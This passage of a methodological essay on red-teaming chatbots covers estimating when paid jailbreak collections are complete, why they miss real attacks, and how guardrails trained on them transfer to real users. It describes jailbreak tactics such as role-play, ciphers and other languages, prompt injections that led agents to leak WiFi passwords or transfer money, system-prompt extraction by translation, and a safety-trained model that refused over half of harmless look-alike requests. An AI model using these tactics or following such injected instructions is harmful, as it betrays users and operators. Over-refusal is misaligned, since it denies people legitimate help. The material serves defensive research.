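Schmitz and Rahmann tested such estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao1 was among the most accurate of the methods that estimate the number of species without knowing the population's size. But it underestimated the total by a wide margin when the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population, or when some species were much more common than others. Attack tactics also vary greatly in how common they are, from plain requests to elaborate ciphers, so Chao1 is more likely to underestimate their number than to overestimate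 it.

### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have used the same estimates to decide when to stop testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to find faults. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each route an input takes through the tested program as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a widely used library for opening image files.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
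|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

It was better to continue at 12 hours and stop at 24. The estimates based on rare paths were a better guide to this than the time since the last discovery, which could have led someone to do the opposite. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths found only to 99.7%.

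The 12-hour estimate implied about 6,370 paths in total, but the estimate after a week was 5,408, so Chao1's supposed minimum had been too high. This may be because Chao1 relies on random sampling, while AFL builds on earlier inputs that reached new paths. Crowdworkers also build on what has worked, so their attacks aren't random samples either. Despite this bias, Böhme found in tests on six programs that the estimators became more accurate as AFL tried more inputs.

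A footnote in Böhme's paper matters more for paid attacks. It limits all the statistical claims to inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files.

### The limit on coverage of real attacks

In the bookshop example, the estimate of 150 tactics likewise counts only those that these workers would use under these instructions. If a quarter of real attacks use tactics that the workers would never use, the paid collection can't cover more than 75% of real attacks, however many attacks the developer buys, and the developer couldn't detect the gap from the collection alone.

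Suppose that tactic *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of paid attacks and *qᵢ* of real ones. As in rarefaction, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent paid attacks is (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected coverage of real attacks is

Σ *qᵢ*[1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ].

If workers never use a tactic, *pᵢ* is zero and the tactic adds nothing to coverage, however large *n* is. Good–Turing estimates coverage only for the special case where real attackers use exactly the same mix of tactics as the workers, so that *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ* and the formula gives the expected sample coverage.

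The two kinds of coverage can differ widely. In the earlier example with five tactics, a quarter of real attacks used a cipher, but none of the paid ones did.

| Paid attacks collected | Expected sample coverage | Expected coverage of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 49% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 75% |

A very large collection can capture tactics that workers seldom think of, but not tactics that the task rules out. If one paid attack in 10,000 used a cipher, a collection of 1,000 attacks would have only a 10% chance of including one, while a collection as large as Anthropic's 38,961 would have a 98% chance.

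More elaborate forecasts have the same weakness. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries to predict the risk among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is impressive for events too rare to observe directly. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and in the misuse tests a single model wrote both. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time.

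*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a similar test. The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with 30% of the resulting pool for evaluation and the other 70% standing in for deployment. This shows that the extrapolation works within one pool of queries, but real attackers may draw on a different one.

### Prolific workers and tactic labels

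Good–Turing also assumes that attacks are independent, which they aren't when a few people write most of them. If one worker invents a tactic and uses it 30 times, it no longer counts as a tactic seen once, even though nobody else thought of it. This makes *f*₁ too low and the estimated sample coverage too high. The effect could be large in Anthropic's collection, where about 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks.

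A bigger collection won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Next-token functional estimation*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) studied sequences in which nearby items tend to be alike. In one simulation, the error of the Good–Turing estimate stayed about the same as the sequence grew. The estimate removes one item at a time, which often leaves similar neighbors in place and makes the item seem less novel than it would without them. They therefore also remove a window of the items that follow. They prove this works under certain conditions, including that the dependence between items fades with distance.

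For crowdworkers, the counterpart is to leave out all of one worker's attacks at a time. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attacks on the bookshop's chatbot use a tactic that only one worker used. An attack by a new worker then has an estimated 20% chance of using a new tactic, so sample coverage for new workers is 80%. A developer who plans to keep the same workers can use the original 97%, but one who plans to recruit others should use the 80%. This method never gives higher coverage than the ordinary one, because any tactic that appears only once was used by only one worker.

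Near-duplicate attacks should similarly count for less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into components and ignores any that all the jailbreaks share. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either, then uses these overlaps to calculate an effective number of jailbreaks. With equal weights and an overlap of 0.5 between every pair, ten jailbreaks count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

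Whether a collection looks saturated can depend on how the attacks are labeled. With only the four broad families in the MLCommons list, *f*₁ would probably be zero and the collection would look complete, although workers might still be inventing new kinds of role-play every day. At the other extreme, if no two attacks have the same label, *f*₁ equals *n* and sample coverage is zero. Dziemian and colleagues had nearly 1,000 clusters of tactics before they reduced them to 27 strategies. Their contest drew more than 270,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly look saturated when labeled by strategy, but it might not when labeled by cluster.

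Labelling mistakes matter most when they produce tactics that appear once. Biologists have the same problem with DNA, where a reading error can look like a rare species. Schmitz and Rahmann point out that biologists often delete all the one-off sequences for this reason, which removes the information that Chao1 needs. If ten of the 30 one-off tactics in the bookshop example were really common tactics under the wrong name, the workers would have found 110 tactics, 20 of them once, and the estimated number still missing would fall from 30 to 13. With so few one-off attacks, people can check each one by hand, and they should before anyone relies on the estimate.

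### More attacks or more people?

If newcomers bring more new tactics than experienced workers do, a developer should spend any additional money on recruitment. Software bug bounties provide some evidence on whether they do. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public programmes on the bounty website HackerOne.

The probability of a hunter finding a *k*th flaw in the same programme was roughly proportional to *k*^−1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times less likely than a first. Hunters' average cumulative rewards rose only as *k*^1.40, too slowly to compensate for the falling odds. But the total number of flaws found in a programme grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person's skills and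 way of thinking uncover only a limited set of flaws. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones.

Companies didn't choose the number or quality of hunters at random, so the study can't prove that recruitment caused the extra finds. Software with many flaws may attract more hunters. Hunters may also leave for easier money elsewhere, and existing programmes did receive fewer reports in months when more new programmes opened. This may partly explain the overall decline after launch. Across all 35 programmes, weekly discoveries fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, reaching a quarter of the first week's level by week 32. But the rate at Twitter stayed almost constant, and the rate at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

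A company can also usually fix a flaw for good, whereas a tactic may keep working on a chatbot for months. The case for newcomers still looks sound, partly because Gray Swan's late-2025 contest also depended on a few individuals for its most widely applicable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues noticed that successes against several models began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy that entrants then reused. If the organisers had stopped at 4,000 attempts per model, they would have missed the increase.

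### Real attacks change after collection ends

A collection that covered every real tactic on the day it closed would still become outdated. Closing it fixes the paid shares *pᵢ* and the size *n* in the coverage formula, but the real shares *qᵢ* keep changing, and new tactics enter the sum with a *pᵢ* of zero.

Many of the new tactics depend on new features. Anthropic's crowdworkers of 2021 and 2022 typed messages to a chatbot that could only reply with text. Later models can read email, run code and make purchases, which exposes them to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%. For attacks that aimed to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A crowdworker who can only type into a chat box can't attack a model with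 hidden instructions. The contest's organisers added new agent capabilities and target behaviours each week, so the task kept changing even for its entrants.

Attackers may also need different tactics for each new feature. The late-2025 contest had separate scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies in each setting, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Saturation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of saturation in another.

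*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and an AI attacker with over 200 strategies. One of its attacks hid text in an image, and the agent that read it sent saved WiFi passwords to the attacker. Another spread its instructions over several harmless-looking notes and messages that together led the agent to transfer money. Even the most robust agent, Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of the tests. Because the attacks took place in a simulation, they show what attackers could do but not how often they do it. But a labeller who saw only one of those notes would have no reason to call it an attack, and a list of tactics for single messages has no obvious category for the combination.

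Collecting attacks in only one language can also exclude tactics. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from models' hidden instructions. Of its 300 successes, 170 involved translation or a language other than English. English attacks might also have worked on some of those models, since the count includes only the first success against each model. But crowdworkers who write only in English would never produce most of these attacks. At one point the AI attacker's automatic search stalled, and a human researcher had to steer it.

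AI can also change the mix of real attacks quickly, because a program can copy and adapt a new tactic with very little effort. But developers can't assume that AI attackers will keep producing varied attacks in their tests. Tava's attacker lost more than a third of its initial variety. In one run, variety fell to 66% of the starting level, recovered to 83% and then fell again, so a single measurement could have been misleading.

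### Defensible stopping rules

Stopping when workers have found nothing new for a while is unreliable, for the same reason that the time since the last discovery was misleading in the fuzzing example. If 3% of attacks use a new tactic, there is a 22% chance that the next 50 will contain none, even if 30 tactics remain to be found. A low success rate is no more reliable, because the rate can fall even when workers haven't run out of new tactics. Stopping because the money has run out is reasonable, as long as nobody presents it as evidence that workers have found every tactic.

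*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) handles budget limits sensibly. For each harmful request, it records how many strategies an attacker tried before one worked. If none works before the budget runs out, it counts the request as "not yet broken", much as survival analysis treats patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial. This produces a discovery curve for jailbreaks. If the curve is still rising when the budget ends, the attacker probably needed more tries.

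A developer can justify stopping payment to one group for one task if the estimated chance of a new tactic has fallen below a chosen level, or if finding the next tactic would cost more than it is worth. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes both measures for software. The calculation should leave out each worker's attacks in turn, unless the same workers would continue. The developer should also consider how dangerous the missing tactics might be, because sample coverage gives a harmless attack the same weight as a devastating one. In the earlier example with two tactics, ciphers were rare but accounted for most of the successful attacks.

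The developer should choose the level, and the dates for checking it, before collection starts. The estimate fluctuates by chance, so anyone who checks every day and stops at the first favourable result will often stop too early. Tava set the criterion for lost variety in advance but decided when to end training after seeing interim results, and so describes the reported confidence intervals as only nominal.

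A developer can check for remaining new tactics by recruiting a final batch of newcomers. If 300 new people each write one attack and none uses a new tactic, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks by similar people would use one. This result depends on how the attacks are labeled, and it applies only to people recruited in the same way for the same task. It doesn't depend on Chao1 or on how many attacks each of the original workers wrote.

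Paid data alone, however much there is, cannot show that a collection covers real attacks. Before stopping on those grounds, the developer needs to compare the collection with a recent sample of real attacks labelled in the same way. If the collection contains the tactics used in 180 of 240 real attacks, its estimated coverage is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 80% if the attacks are independent. The sample will also have gaps, but it can reveal tactics that the workers never used, and the developer can then ask the workers to use them.

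Developers who decide to stop collecting attacks should also decide what would make them start again, such as a new model, a new type of input, access to a new tool or an unfamiliar tactic in the logs. Software testers have begun to automate this choice. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses records from 15 software projects to predict which days' changes are likely to introduce vulnerabilities, then schedules extra fuzzing for those days. In simulations, the best version needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, fewer than simple rules that ignored the predictions. Chatbot developers would need similar records of which changes led to new attacks, and will have to rely on judgement until they have them. Collecting attacks on a regular schedule also helps, because attackers can change their methods even when the developer has changed nothing. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update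 their results every quarter through further contests, with new scenarios and the latest models.

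## Whether defences built on paid attacks hold against real users

A defence trained on paid attacks might stop real ones even if the paid attacks have an unrealistic mix of tactics, and a realistic mix might not be enough for the defence to succeed against them. Developers can check this with a transfer test, training a defence on attacks from one source and measuring how well it stops attacks from another.

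### How to run a transfer test

Suppose the bookshop's developer has trained a filter on paid attacks and wants to know whether it will stop customers from learning the end of the detective novel. Testing it on customers' attacks isn't enough. If it catches 70%, the paid training data may be to blame, or customers' attacks may simply be hard to recognise. The developer therefore trains a second filter on an equal number of customers' attacks and compares the two, with these invented results:

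| Filter trained on | Paid attacks caught | Customers' later attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid attacks | 95% | 70% |
| Customers' attacks | 80% | 85% |

Filters trained on paid attacks stop a share of customers' attacks that is 15 percentage points lower. The second filter misses 15% of attacks for other reasons, such as new tactics.

The test attacks should be more recent than the training attacks and come from different users. If the developer splits a log at random, copies of the same jailbreak will end up in both the training and test sets, and the filter will look better than it is. The test also needs attacks that the existing defence blocked as well as ones it missed. If it includes only the missed ones, the existing defence will score badly however many attacks it normally blocks, as the classifiers in the 2019 experiment did when they scored zero.

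A filter that blocks everything catches every attack, so the test must include harmless requests, including some that resemble attacks. The developer should adjust both filters to the same false alarm rate before comparing them. To show with 95% confidence that it flags fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, a filter has to process about 3,000 harmless requests without flagging any.

Test results also depend on the proportion of messages that are attacks. If a filter catches 99.7% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless messages, more than 99% of its flags are correct when one message in six is an attack, but only about half are correct when one in 1,000 is. F1 scores depend on this proportion, so they aren't comparable between test sets with different shares of attacks.

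### Filters and real messages in 2023

No published study has the full design, but several cover parts of it. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat, their set of real opening messages to a chatbot, into two halves. They trained one copy of a small language model on the first half and other copies on older datasets, which came mostly from social media or from language models. They then tested all the copies on the second half.

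| Training data | Toxic messages caught | Flags that were correct | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older datasets combined | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of earlier chatbots) | 46.7% | 59.5% | 32.3% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements) | 61.3% | 20.4% | 80.0% |
| ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

The copy trained on real chatbot messages did best by a wide margin. The ToxiGen copy caught nearly as many jailbreaks, but four out of five of its flags were wrong, which shows why catch rates mean little on their own. None of the older datasets was a collection of paid attacks on chatbots, as Anthropic's is, so the experiment shows that real messages are valuable but not that paid attacks are a poor substitute. The 83.5% is probably too high, because Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat at random and all of it came from the same two weeks.

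Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard comes closer to a direct test. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took opening messages from Anthropic's paid collection, generated new replies with one of Meta's models, and had Meta's in-house red team label the results. They trained the classifier on three-quarters of the 13,997 examples. On ToxicChat, it matched or beat the moderation tools available at the time.

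Llama Guard beat the other tools on ToxicChat even though sexual content, which dominated the toxic messages in WildChat, made up only 4% of the unsafe prompts in its training data. But those tools missed most of ToxicChat's toxic messages, so they were easy to beat. Llama Guard was also built on a much larger language model, and its instructions included a brief description of ToxicChat's own definition of toxicity. Inan and colleagues didn't train a version on real messages, so their results don't show how much protection was lost by training on paid data instead.

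BlenderBot 3's original safety classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments and crowdworkers' messages. Xu and colleagues trained a new version on the same data plus labelled messages from the chatbot's public website. The table shows F1 scores for unsafe messages.

| Test data | Original classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the public website | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
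| Attacks from the 2019 experiment | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary offensive messages from 2019 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that real users can differ greatly from crowdworkers and that a classifier needs training data from the setting where it will be used. The conclusion is reasonable, but the jump from 51.4 to 98.4 exaggerates the effect because the original classifier was running on the website, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. The update also made the classifier worse at catching the 2019 attacks, although Xu and colleagues describe results on the standard datasets as unaffected.

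The researchers also tried to make the chatbot itself safer by training a smaller version to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. In the most adversarial conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 64.2% to 99.4%. But when the chatbot learned a single stock reply, it also gave that reply in harmless conversations, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from 83.3% to 39.7%. Varying the wording and adding examples of when not to change the subject raised the share of good replies to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were still safe. The safety figures are partly circular, because the updated classifier both selected the unsafe training examples and judged the results.

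### WildJailbreak's training mixes

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* has the most detailed published comparison of training mixes, run on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. The researchers built a dataset, WildJailbreak, with four types of request: plain harmful ones, harmless ones that resemble them, and disguised versions of both. Language models wrote all the requests, using tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for the disguised ones. The researchers then added different parts of WildJailbreak to a general training set with all refusals removed.

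The first three columns of figures in the table show attack success rates, and the last two show how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | Community jailbreaks | WildJailbreak attacks | Plain harmless requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| None, but original refusals kept | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
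| Existing public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
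| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The existing public data included Anthropic's paid data and the community jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. Training on it clearly helped only against community jailbreaks, which came from the same source as part of the training data. The replies in the data, rather than the paid attacks, may explain why it didn't clearly help against other attacks. The researchers point out that some of these datasets were designed to show which of two replies was better, and the better reply can still be a poor example to copy.

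Training on all four types of data cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's own attacks to 1.7%, but the training and test attacks came from the same process. Community jailbreaks still succeeded 14.0% of the time, which is a better guide to how well the defence transfers to other attacks. That test isn't fully independent either, because some of WildJailbreak's tactics came from WildChat, where users had copied well-known community jailbreaks.

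The last column shows why measuring attack success alone is not enough. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded least often, at 0.2%, against the model trained only on harmful requests, but that model also refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Adding harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated these refusals.

### Do hard examples help with ordinary ones?

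These studies compare datasets that differ in many ways at once. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) isolated one difference by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Each worker read a short Wikipedia passage and wrote five questions that it answered. Everyone earned $0.75 for each set of five, and workers with a model to fool earned another $0.15 for each question the model answered wrongly. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

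The researchers then trained several models on the questions. Training on the adversarial questions generally improved results on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, for instance, got 21.9% of answers exactly right on a test that other researchers had designed to fool that type of model, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 outside tests, most of them not adversarial, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six. The 20-round study of language inference likewise found no advantage for adversarial data on outside tests.

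Some chatbot users write jailbreaks, and others simply ask for something forbidden. Answering questions about Wikipedia isn't a safety task, but the WildJailbreak results and the 2019 classifier experiment also suggest that training a defence only on clever attacks can leave it weaker against plain ones.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions usually made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model. Developers who keep only successful attacks may therefore be throwing away useful data.

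### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Many companies now screen chatbot messages with a guardrail, a separate and usually small model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrails on published prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

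Part of the gap may come from the mix of prompts. Only ten of the new prompts were harmless, compared with as many as 600 of the published ones, so a guardrail that rarely flags anything would do worse on the new set regardless of how well it generalises. But the mix can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's fall, because its scores imply that it caught at least 83% of the harmful published prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that some guardrails had been trained on the published prompts. The study shows that success on familiar attacks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks get past guardrails, because no real attackers wrote the new prompts.

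Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested a guardrail on customers' traffic. The Chinese security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers, deployed the guardrail on 30 March 2026. Sangfor's own security staff, who, like crowdworkers, are paid to imagine attacks, made most of its training examples. In the two months after deployment, the researchers identified messages that got past the guardrail and built test sets for six new threats. Three were new disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were new kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling.

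The guardrail's F1 scores on the six threats ranged from 21.6 to 84.1, compared with 77.0 to 93.7 on public benchmarks. The researchers chose these threats because the guardrail had failed on them, so the scores don't measure its average performance on customer traffic. They do show that a guardrail can score well on benchmarks and still have serious gaps.

The guardrail also both missed harmful messages and flagged harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling messages. It caught 97% of harmful role-plays but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, so it had apparently learned to flag role-play itself.

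Defences trained on real attacks also go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a month of community jailbreaks and harmless WildChat messages from early 2023, then tested it on data from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector's performance might have declined faster with more varied attacks, because most of the jailbreaks in the data were repeated samples of only 76 templates.

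### When mismatched tactics don't matter

A defence that judges an attack's goal or the chatbot's reply may not need realistic tactics in its training data. Suppose the bookshop's filter reads the chatbot's reply and blocks any that reveals the culprit. It can do this whether the customer used role-play, a false justification or another language, as long as it can interpret the reply. A filter trained entirely on plain requests could stop a role-play that no crowdworker had thought of, though a reply in cipher might still get past it.

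Piet and colleagues built a detector on a similar principle. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the user's request from the text around it. The detector then puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text and sends each resulting prompt to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the detector classifies the text as a jailbreak. It doesn't need to be trained on examples of jailbreaks.

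This method missed more of the 2023 jailbreaks than the trained detector did, but it did better against two automated attack methods that were absent from the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% from one and 79% from the other, while the trained detector caught 10% and 14%. However, this method can't recognise a jailbreak that works for only one request, and it needs several extra model calls for each suspicious message.

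In Lin and colleagues' test, a classifier that saw only the chatbot's replies caught 54.4% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks, compared with 83.5% for one that saw only the users' messages. The lower figure may understate how well judging replies works, because the classifiers were scored on whether the user's message was toxic. If the chatbot politely refused a toxic message, a classifier that rated the refusal harmless would still have been marked wrong.

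Conversely, a defence can fail even when its training data includes every tactic attackers use. Sangfor's guardrail missed undisguised harmful content because nobody had trained it on those subjects. Attackers can also reword a familiar tactic until it gets through. Recorded attacks don't test for this, because their writers weren't trying to beat the new defence. Piet and colleagues, for example, assume that attackers don't know about their detector. Developers should therefore let people attack a defence directly after it passes a test on recorded attacks.

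### Giving attackers real tactics to work from

If defences built on paid attacks work poorly against real users, a developer can show workers tactics from the logs and ask for variations. Kaushik and colleagues suggest something similar, giving workers existing questions to edit so that they don't all end up using whatever fools the model fastest. At Anthropic's old rates on Mechanical Turk, 1,000 such attacks would cost $1,500 to $1,900, and the developer would also need time to find the tactics.

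The best evidence that this works comes from projects in which language models wrote the variations. For each new threat, Sangfor's staff spent about two hours confirming it and preparing a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then generated about 4,000 harmful and harmless messages, and the system selected some of them to train an updated guardrail. After six updates, F1 scores on the six threats were between 96.2 and 99.2, and scores on public benchmarks had barely changed. In tests right after the role-play update, the guardrail flagged under 2% of harmless role-plays.

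Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Ming and colleagues also found that training only on messages the old guardrail had misclassified or classified with low confidence lowered F1 by eight to nine points, which fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding about successful attacks.

The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the language models wrote that language poorly. Crowdworkers who speak it might do better. The system also can't handle attacks that develop over several exchanges, and people may have an advantage there too.

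In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a moderation model on 86,759 examples from several sources. About 2% came from real chat logs and 11% from existing datasets written by annotators, including Anthropic's paid attacks. Most of the rest were synthetic, and many of those used tactics from the logs. The researchers found that every component mattered to the model's performance. However, they used OpenAI's moderation service to label the real messages as harmful or harmless, so disguised attacks that the service missed could have entered the training data labelled as harmless.

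### Recruiting from jailbreak communities

Developers can also hire people who already write jailbreaks. These hobbyists may know tactics that crowdworkers don't, and Gray Swan's contests show that a few such people can produce attacks that work on many models. The evidence that hiring them would improve a defence is indirect. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the training mix that contained community jailbreaks helped against other community jailbreaks but did little against anything else. Hobbyists also differ from criminals and from bored or angry users, so recruiting them would still leave some kinds of real attacker unrepresented. Like returning crowdworkers, some may hold back their best attacks.

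### Reweighting paid attacks

Reweighting is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new attacks. If a tactic makes up a share *pᵢ* of paid attacks and *qᵢ* of real ones, each paid attack that uses it gets a weight of *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*. In the earlier bookshop example, requests in another language made up 5% of paid attacks and 35% of real ones, so each paid one gets a weight of seven. Plain requests made up 60% of paid attacks and 20% of real ones, so each paid one gets a weight of one third.

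Large weights make the estimate less certain. Among the four tactics that crowdworkers used, requests in another language would make up only 5% of the attacks but carry 47% of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 reweighted attacks would be about as informative as 204 attacks with the right mix.

Reweighting can't account for tactics that crowdworkers never used. A quarter of real attacks in the example used a cipher and no paid ones did, so the paid attacks provide no success rate for ciphers. If the reweighted success rate for the other four tactics is 4%, the overall rate could be anything from 3%, if ciphers never work, to 28%, if they always do. Reweighting also doesn't help if customers use the same tactics more skilfully than crowdworkers do.

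The real frequencies are also hard to obtain. Piet and colleagues didn't have them, so they sampled jailbreaks according to votes on a website, assuming that half the users would pick popular jailbreaks and the other half would pick ones that were gaining votes quickly. They also removed 1,036 prompts, mostly long role-plays meant to produce explicit content, because these weren't reusable for other requests. That made sense for their purpose, but many real users want such content, so the sample may differ greatly from what people send.

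The frequency of attacks can also change quickly. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in a small trial of BlenderBot 3 before its launch than after news coverage brought in the public, so weights based on attack frequencies in the trial would have been wrong within weeks.

### Refreshing tests and training from deployment

Of these remedies, only regular updates from deployment can follow changes in real attacks, and the evidence for them is fairly strong. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the version they never updated. It did equally well whether people or the detector itself labelled each week's messages, so the updates needed no human labelling after the first month.

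Self-labelling works only while attacks change slowly. A detector that starts with too little data, or encounters a new kind of attack, will label some attacks as harmless and then train on those wrong labels. When the researchers cut the initial training data to one week, the self-labelling version caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while the version with human labels still caught 99.8%. Developers should therefore have people check a random sample of messages, including ones that no filter flagged, and keep some recent attacks out of the training data for testing.

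Privacy limits how much developers can use real users' conversations. Piet and colleagues wrote that testing on model providers' own traffic would be the most accurate method, but that privacy restrictions made it infeasible for them. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the messages might contain personal information, and they removed by hand any such information they found. Xu and colleagues let users withhold individual conversations and removed identifying details from the rest before showing them to crowdworkers.

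*WILDCHAT-50M* (2025), a dataset built on WildChat, warns that users' messages may still contain personal details that WildChat's safeguards missed. These precautions can also make the data less representative of real attackers, since people who withhold their conversations may attack differently from those who share them.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving crowdworkers a description of a tactic instead of the message it came from. They can also run transfer tests on private logs and publish only the catch rates and false alarm rates, but outsiders could not then check how the developers found the attacks or decided which ones to count.
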